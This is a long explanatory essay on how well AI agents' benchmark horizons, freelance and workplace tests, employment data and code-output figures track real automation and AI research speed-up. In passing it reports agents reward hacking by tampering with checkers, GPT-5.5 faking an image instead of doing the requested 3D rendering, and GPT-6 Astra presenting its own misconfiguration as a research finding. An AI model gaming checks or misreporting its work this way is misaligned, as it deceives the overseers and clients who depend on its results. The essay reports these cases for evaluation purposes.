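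Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, but they also succeed at more of the long ones. On a logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons, *b* is about 0.8 and GPT-5 completes 24% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would complete 6%. The curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes for a constant failure rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

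The difference seems to arise mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If each of six attempts had an independent 50% chance, all six would succeed on only one task in 64. Human working time therefore reflects only part of what makes a task hard for AI. Errors in the human timings would also flatten the curve, but they could not make an agent succeed every time at one task and never at another.

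### Successes that should not count

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks their work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for these reward hacks in its runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating before OpenAI released the model. METR changed or dropped tasks in January 2026 for several reasons, including that some were easy to cheat on.

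Undetected cheating could considerably inflate a measured horizon, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer and a small error in the rate therefore moves the horizon a lot. If METR had counted cheating as success in a tenth of GPT-5's runs near its horizon, the true success rate there would have been 40%, and the 50% horizon would have been about 1 hour 25 minutes instead of the original 2 hours 17 minutes. Scoring can also be too harsh. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost credit for aiming at the score their instructions had told them to reach.

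### Passing the tests and being good enough

An agent can pass a benchmark without cheating and still produce poor work. SWE-bench counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes written by recent agents. An agent that scores 80% on the benchmark might therefore produce acceptable code about 40% of the time.

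That figure describes an agent's first draft. Human programmers normally revise their work after reviewers comment on it, and METR warns that better prompting or feedback could make the agents more useful. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstate how much finished work an agent delivers, but weaker evidence about what a programmer and an agent can deliver together.

Many jobs have no tests. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that change. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues rated their own tasks for this kind of messiness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in the study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the number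 is out of date, but it shows how much the headline result depended on tidy tasks.

METR's November tasks are a newer test of the same weakness. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the new kinds of task and was not surprised by the results. The tasks test judgement that AI research needs, so the results are stronger evidence against the faster view than against the claim that agents will take over routine computer work.

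*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a post on the blog emptysqua.re, confidently predicts that within five years some models will succeed at half of month-long software tasks that can be checked automatically. Much real software work can't be checked this way, and mistakes can have consequences before anyone notices them. How well benchmarks predict useful work may therefore depend on how many jobs people can rewrite as tasks with an automatic check.

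Horizons also vary by field. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at similar rates. If both kept doubling every four months, computer use would be about two years behind. Self-driving horizons were growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

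### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam makes the most direct challenge in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI and Google had published how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths in their own staff's work. Naam used these data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

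Naam found that these horizons were 33 times shorter than benchmarks would predict at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. The predicted horizons are therefore roughly nine hours and six hours. METR did not measure them; Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index score is uncertain by about three points, which changes the prediction by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the rule may not hold for models stronger than those METR had tested. Still, errors of this size would be far too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

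Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim matters more because a constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. A widening gap would support the view that progress will be slower.

### How much of the gap comes from the comparison

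Part of the gap comes from whose time the researchers count. METR's contractors do not know the project, and people who work on the same software every day can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such people and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. If those people are only three times faster, an elevenfold gap remains. Naam knows of this difference in speed but argues that it cannot explain the whole gap.

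The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers may keep the jobs they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the agents' success rate. They may also give agents harder jobs as the models improve, which could keep the success rate flat even as ability rises. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies implied a two- to threefold gap, far smaller than Naam's.

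Flawed requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve shaped like GPT-5's, this shortens its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3. If one request in five is impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam's adjustment for flawed requests at OpenAI is sensible, but the 16-minute result depends heavily on it, though he writes that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

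METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR scores its tasks automatically, while OpenAI estimates how often agents complete a researcher's task on their own, so a task that needed one correction does not count as a success. The success rate also varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix, which suggests that some of the gap is real.

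OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. The last two rows of this table come from a logistic curve drawn through each month's two success rates, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
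| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculated 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. Both estimates are crude, especially the 80% one, which extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. But they fit Naam's finding and suggest that it depends on using the 80% threshold.

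The success rate that matters depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can quickly see that an attempt has failed may be satisfied with an agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour jobs. A company that wants to stop supervising its agents needs them to succeed 80% of the time or much more. The forecast that agents will *help* with most computer work is therefore better supported than the forecast that they will take it over.

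METR had warned about most of this before Naam wrote. It says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its human completion times come from people without context, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs are less clearly specified than those tasks. It found that AI success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam's result thus contradicts METR less than it contradicts forecasts that apply METR's trend directly to real work, and he credits METR with understanding the problem.

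### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could measure the separate causes of the gap by applying both methods to the same tasks. An AI company would draw a random sample of the tasks its staff do, including those they never give to agents. People who know the project and people who don't would each complete a share of the tasks while being timed. Agents would then attempt every task several times, and automatic tests and experienced reviewers would score the results. The reviewers should not know whether a person or an agent did the work, since they would reject some human work too.

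Comparing the two groups' times would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the project, and comparing the test scores with the reviewers' decisions would show how much comes from a stricter standard. The rest would be due to the kind of task. Repeating the experiment with new models on the same tasks would also show whether the gap is widening, because staff couldn't change the mix of tasks by giving agents harder jobs. To do this, a company would have to preserve old versions of its software and data, and keep the solutions out of its training data.

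OpenAI's regular figures will offer an easier test. If the calculated 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, agents should complete half of eight-hour research tasks by about August 2027. The success rate on tasks that take people 10 to 30 minutes will be at least as informative. If it stays near 80% while success on long tasks keeps rising, task length probably has little to do with the remaining failures. They may come from unclear requests, missing context or faulty tools, which companies can try to fix without waiting for a better model.

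## Are agents replacing paid digital labour?

In March 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,000 US adults about AI at work. A fifth of workers said AI had taken over some of their tasks, and 15% of users said it had let them take on new ones, according to InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026). On the day they used AI most, 62.5% of users gave it only one or two quick tasks, and about 6% relied on it heavily for complex projects. AI is therefore already doing some work that employers used to pay people for, but workers who lose some tasks may still keep their jobs.

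### How automating tasks affects jobs

Automating some of the tasks in a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose an accountant spends an hour on bookkeeping and an hour on advice for each client, and so can serve 20 clients in a 40-hour week. If AI takes over the bookkeeping, the accountant can serve 40. An hour of advice is then worth more to the firm because it is enough to serve a client, who previously needed two hours of the accountant's time.

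Whether the firm still needs as many accountants depends on how many more clients it can find. Suppose it passes on the whole saving and halves its price. Economists use the elasticity of demand, ε, to describe how strongly sales respond to price, and the number of accountants the firm needs changes by a factor of

2^(ε − 1)

The firm needs 29% fewer accountants if ε is 0.5, the same number if ε is 1, and 41% more if ε is 1.5. If it instead kept its prices and took the saving as profit, it would need half as many. It could also let its accountants work shorter hours. Customers may receive much of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it.

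Firms that need fewer people often cut hiring before they lay anyone off. If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces only two thirds of them, its workforce shrinks by 5% a year while its hiring falls by a third. People looking for their first job would notice this long before people who already have jobs.

The tasks that AI doesn't do keep workers employed only while people are still needed for them. If AI can do every task in a job, or so many that one person can handle the rest for a whole department, higher demand will not save most of the jobs.

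### When an agent is cheaper than a person

A company can try an agent first and have a person redo the work if the agent fails. It pays for the agent and for checking the result every time, but it pays the person only after a failure. This saves money if

agent cost + checking cost < *p* × *h*

where *p* is the agent's success rate and *h* is what the person costs. For a $400 task and a 50% success rate, the agent and the check together must cost less than $200. If the person's work needs checking too, only the extra checking counts.

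The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses one in ten, and each missed failure costs the company $5,000. In the $400 example, the threshold falls from $200 to −$30, so the agent would not be worth using even if it were free. This is one reason companies may adopt agents quickly for work they can check reliably, such as code with good tests, and slowly where mistakes are expensive and hard to see.

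The cost of running an agent varies widely. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. A cheaper model may be good enough for those tasks, so the price of the most capable model is a poor guide to the cost of automation.

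### Tests on work that people were paid to do

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. In the original study, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor while generating 22% fewer tokens.

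Most real assignments come with less explanation than the tasks OpenAI uses. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on detailed, self-contained tasks that need little background knowledge. It contrasts this approach with the Remote Labor Index, which uses the vaguer briefs that freelancers receive from clients.

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, which took freelancers over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

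An agent receives the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a paying client would accept its work as at least as good. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of projects.

| Date | Best agent | Successful projects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
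| October 2025 | Best at launch | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

Better models do not explain all of this rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, the researchers also adopted stronger harnesses and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The latest jump is harder to attribute to the setup. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on the same November ranking, the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. With only 240 projects, random variation could move Fable 5.2's score by about six points in either direction, far less than its lead.

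According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), the Center for AI Safety calculates that the score has doubled every three months and thinks AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score cannot double twice more, because that would take it past 100%. A more sensible extrapolation uses the odds of success, which rose about 27-fold in the year to November. At that rate, the best agent would succeed at 80% of the projects by about June 2027. However, a single new model accounted for more than a quarter of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), so the date is very uncertain.

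Agents do best at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organising data. They struggle with projects in which many files have to match, such as architectural drawings and 3D models of the same house. Even programming projects often fail. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer, so METR's time horizons are a poor guide to this kind of work. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours.

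The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, when the client wanted a picture made from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and agents are still bad at that. A client who hires an agent therefore needs a competent person to check the work, which can cost more than the agent.

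An agent is worth hiring for a freelance project if running it and checking its work cost less than the project's price multiplied by the agent's success rate. At Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the limit is $32 for the median project, priced at $200, and $92 for one of average price, about $580. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the limits are $83 and $241. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 used that much on every project, it would be too expensive for the median project but would leave about $90 for checking an average one. If agents are as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, these figures suggest that they went from clearly uneconomic to roughly breaking even on freelance work within a few months.

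The index leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so a high score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that improves on such tests to become more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI can automate a whole profession.

### Trying to automate Epoch

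Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, which requires more background knowledge. It gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

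In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

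Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not change this conclusion in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither they nor four other models met Epoch's standard for employees. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 had just matched professionals on two projects in five. These results are compatible because an agent can produce many acceptable pieces of work without being reliable enough to employ.

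Epoch's test also understates progress because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Many offices will probably adopt agents this way, handing over each task once agents can do it reliably, while the job itself continues.

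Running a business requires an agent to choose its own tasks and deal with the consequences. In 2025 Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, and the Stockholm café run by an AI agent lost most of its cash in two months. A more recent trial started better. Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. That is a lot of skilled work from one short request, but the business will succeed only if customers buy the service.

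### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects and knew the code well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

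METR published the trial as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Random assignment makes it much better evidence than a survey, but it was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%. The participants also had less to gain from AI than most programmers, because they already knew their projects and had high standards for code. They spent time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its suggestions, more than half of which they rejected.

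METR began a larger version in August 2025, but the design stopped working as the tools improved. METR explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

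Held-back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to another 50, saving 25% overall. If developers hold back 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up, it will appear to save only 8%.

Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both ranges of uncertainty included no effect, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Its 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, including those from AI companies' staff.

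### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some projects from 2026 are too large to dismiss as a misperception. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and now belongs to Anthropic. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Nobody could have read all the code in that time, since it would have meant reading about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night.

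*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, a tenth of what five engineers would cost for a year at $120 an hour. According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase, which would have taken a team more than two months.

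These projects suit agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and its tests can catch many mistakes automatically. Companies also publicise their successes more often than their failures, and no one ran a comparison group. The examples show that agents can do some very large jobs cheaply, but they can't be used to estimate the average effect on programmers' work.

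Agents can also do more with less guidance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system from an empty folder in eight days, coordinating more than 1,000 other agents. The system boots on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. Turning the prototype into a dependable product would take much more work.

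It is also unclear how much paid labour these projects replaced. Many companies put off rewriting old software because it is expensive. If a company would never have hired a team for the job, the agents produced additional software without taking work from anyone.

### What the employment studies compare

The evidence for job losses is strongest among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The same economists' August 2025 study, which used payroll records, found a 13% relative decline. It compared workers within the same firms, so the decline did not simply reflect firms that were doing badly. But those firms could have needed fewer programmers for other reasons, such as hiring too many during the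 pandemic.

A relative gap can also overstate job losses. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If five move from the first group to the second, employment in exposed jobs will be almost 10% lower than in other jobs, though everyone still has a job.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than from layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

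This result depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. In a workforce of 30 million, overestimating normal growth by half a percentage point a year would create a gap of about a million jobs in six and a half years. The timing also weakens the case that agents caused the decline, which began in spring 2023, more than two years before coding agents became good at hard problems. Chatbots might have contributed by then, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are at least as likely to have started the decline.

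French data fit the pattern expected from reduced hiring. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, while total headcount has not discernibly fallen. But the fall in permanent hiring could also reflect firms switching to temporary contracts because they were unsure about the future, and AI is only one possible source of that uncertainty.

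Statistics Canada was more sceptical. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A generally weak job market for young people could explain this. AI may have made the decline worse in some occupations, but if so, hiring there should have fallen further than elsewhere.

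The four studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things. None found that AI had caused mass unemployment. The French and Stanford results suggest that AI has probably already cost some young people jobs in exposed occupations, but the Canadian result suggests that AI may not explain the whole decline. Most of the data predate the agents of late 2026.

Companies' own explanations for job cuts add little evidence. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month, so this is around 1% of the six-month total. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying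 so.

Freelance work should react faster, because clients can stop buying it immediately. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. This fits the idea that automation makes the remaining work more valuable. But larger projects do not make up for lost work if clients now use AI for many of the small projects they used to post. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit if freelancers see AI as an opportunity.

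### What would settle the question

A large employer could give agents to randomly chosen teams several months before the others and compare the two groups' output, hours, hiring and prices. Assigning whole teams rather than individual tasks would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to switch between working with AI and without it. The experiment would also show whether managers use the saved time to reduce staff or to take on more work, which a productivity study cannot show.

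Researchers could use data from freelance platforms to study the wider market. Agents are now good at making sound effects and logos but still bad at architectural drawings. If agents are replacing freelancers, total spending on sound effects and logos should fall relative to spending on architectural drawings, starting soon after agents pass the cost threshold. If spending on both fell at the same time, that would point to a weak economy. The platforms already have the data on postings, prices and hours, but they would need to publish totals as well as averages.

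For employment as a whole, timing will be the best evidence of whether agents are replacing workers. Interest rates and pandemic hiring should matter less each year. If agents are the cause, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs should widen in 2027 and spread from new graduates to experienced workers as agents become reliable at more of their tasks.

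## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

AI companies have given agents more of their own work than most employers have, and they use models that outsiders can't buy. The best measurement of how this affects the pace of research comes from METR, which found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the other evidence is about how much researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. That evidence is easier to collect, but a company can write far more code without making much faster progress.

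### Code, agents and spending

Code output per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude writes most of this code, and some of it is for jobs that people had been putting off. Anthropic reports that in April Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had evidently not considered the job worth that much time, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

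OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the company's November figures, reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day in October, up from half a workday in May. At their busiest, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

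Spending rose quickly too. The table shows researchers' daily use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At list prices, the median researcher's agents now cost $2,400 a day, twice as much as a junior AI researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour. OpenAI's own costs are lower, and researchers don't pay for agents out of their salaries. Heavy spending therefore shows that they find agents useful, but not that the agents are worth $2,400 a day.

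In August, OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that it had much more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The company's internal help desks provide better evidence that agents remove obstacles. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because attendance fell.

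### Which research tasks agents finish

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents finish research tasks on their own (for example, 46% for two- to four-hour tasks in October). The classifier reads researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded.

OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome when it introduced this method in September. If the classifier could not judge a fifth of all sessions and all of those had failed, a reported success rate of 46% would really be 37%. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. The trend's direction is credible, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

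Success varies greatly with the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

As a rough calculation, suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task from scratch if the agent fails. At March's 23% success rate, the average task would take 2 hours 39 minutes of the researcher's time, a 1.1-fold speedup. At October's 46%, it would take 1 hour 57 minutes, a 1.5-fold speedup. Researchers can gain more by running several agents at once, if they have enough useful tasks for them and time to check the results.

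### Choosing what to try

Agents still contribute much less to deciding which research to do. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents write at OpenAI. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.

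Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026. At each one, a researcher working on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then picked the better of the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

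Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although the judge may be biased towards ideas similar to those it would generate.

Agents have also run a whole project. Anthropic had teams of Claude agents research how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

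These results show that agents can find good methods when a computer can score the outcome. They give little evidence of whether an agent would have known the problem was worth a week of work. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on its harness.

### What eight times the code is worth

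Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Kwa shows that economists' standard tools can extract an estimate of researcher uplift from them. He starts with a formula known as the Cobb–Douglas production function:

*Y* = *q*₁^β × *q*₂^(1 − β)

*Y* is a researcher's total output, *q*₁ is the amount of code, *q*₂ is the amount of everything else (such as thinking, planning and writing), and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, researcher uplift is *M*^β. Kwa takes β to be about a half. Anthropic's eightfold increase then gives

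8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This is more than the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law would allow, because Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, while Kwa allows researchers to do the work differently. When code takes little effort to produce, a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Kwa argues that researchers must be doing something like this. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, they would have no reason to write more than twice as much of it, but they write eight times as much.

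He also tried other values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend 17% of their time on it and get an uplift of 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, coding is 4.8 times as fast and takes up 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.9. The two uplifts are close partly by luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when code output has grown by a factor of about *e*², or 7.4.

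However, the calculation assumes that today's code is as useful, line for line, as the code people used to write. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- **Wordier code.** In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to 2.1.
- **Less useful code.** People ask agents for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. If half of Anthropic's code were of this kind and worth a tenth as much as the rest, uplift would again be about 2.1. With wordier code as well, it would be about 1.6.
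- **Easier code.** AI probably speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code. Kwa finds that this alone lowers uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The result also depends on β. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2. But Kwa's figures leave out any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

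Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. He seems too confident, since two moderate discounts together would lower the estimate to 1.6. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how much of its new code people use.

### From busier researchers to faster progress

Research also needs compute, so the pace of progress rises less than researchers' output does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that research speed-up is roughly researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the factor by which compute grows to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 gives a speed-up of 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

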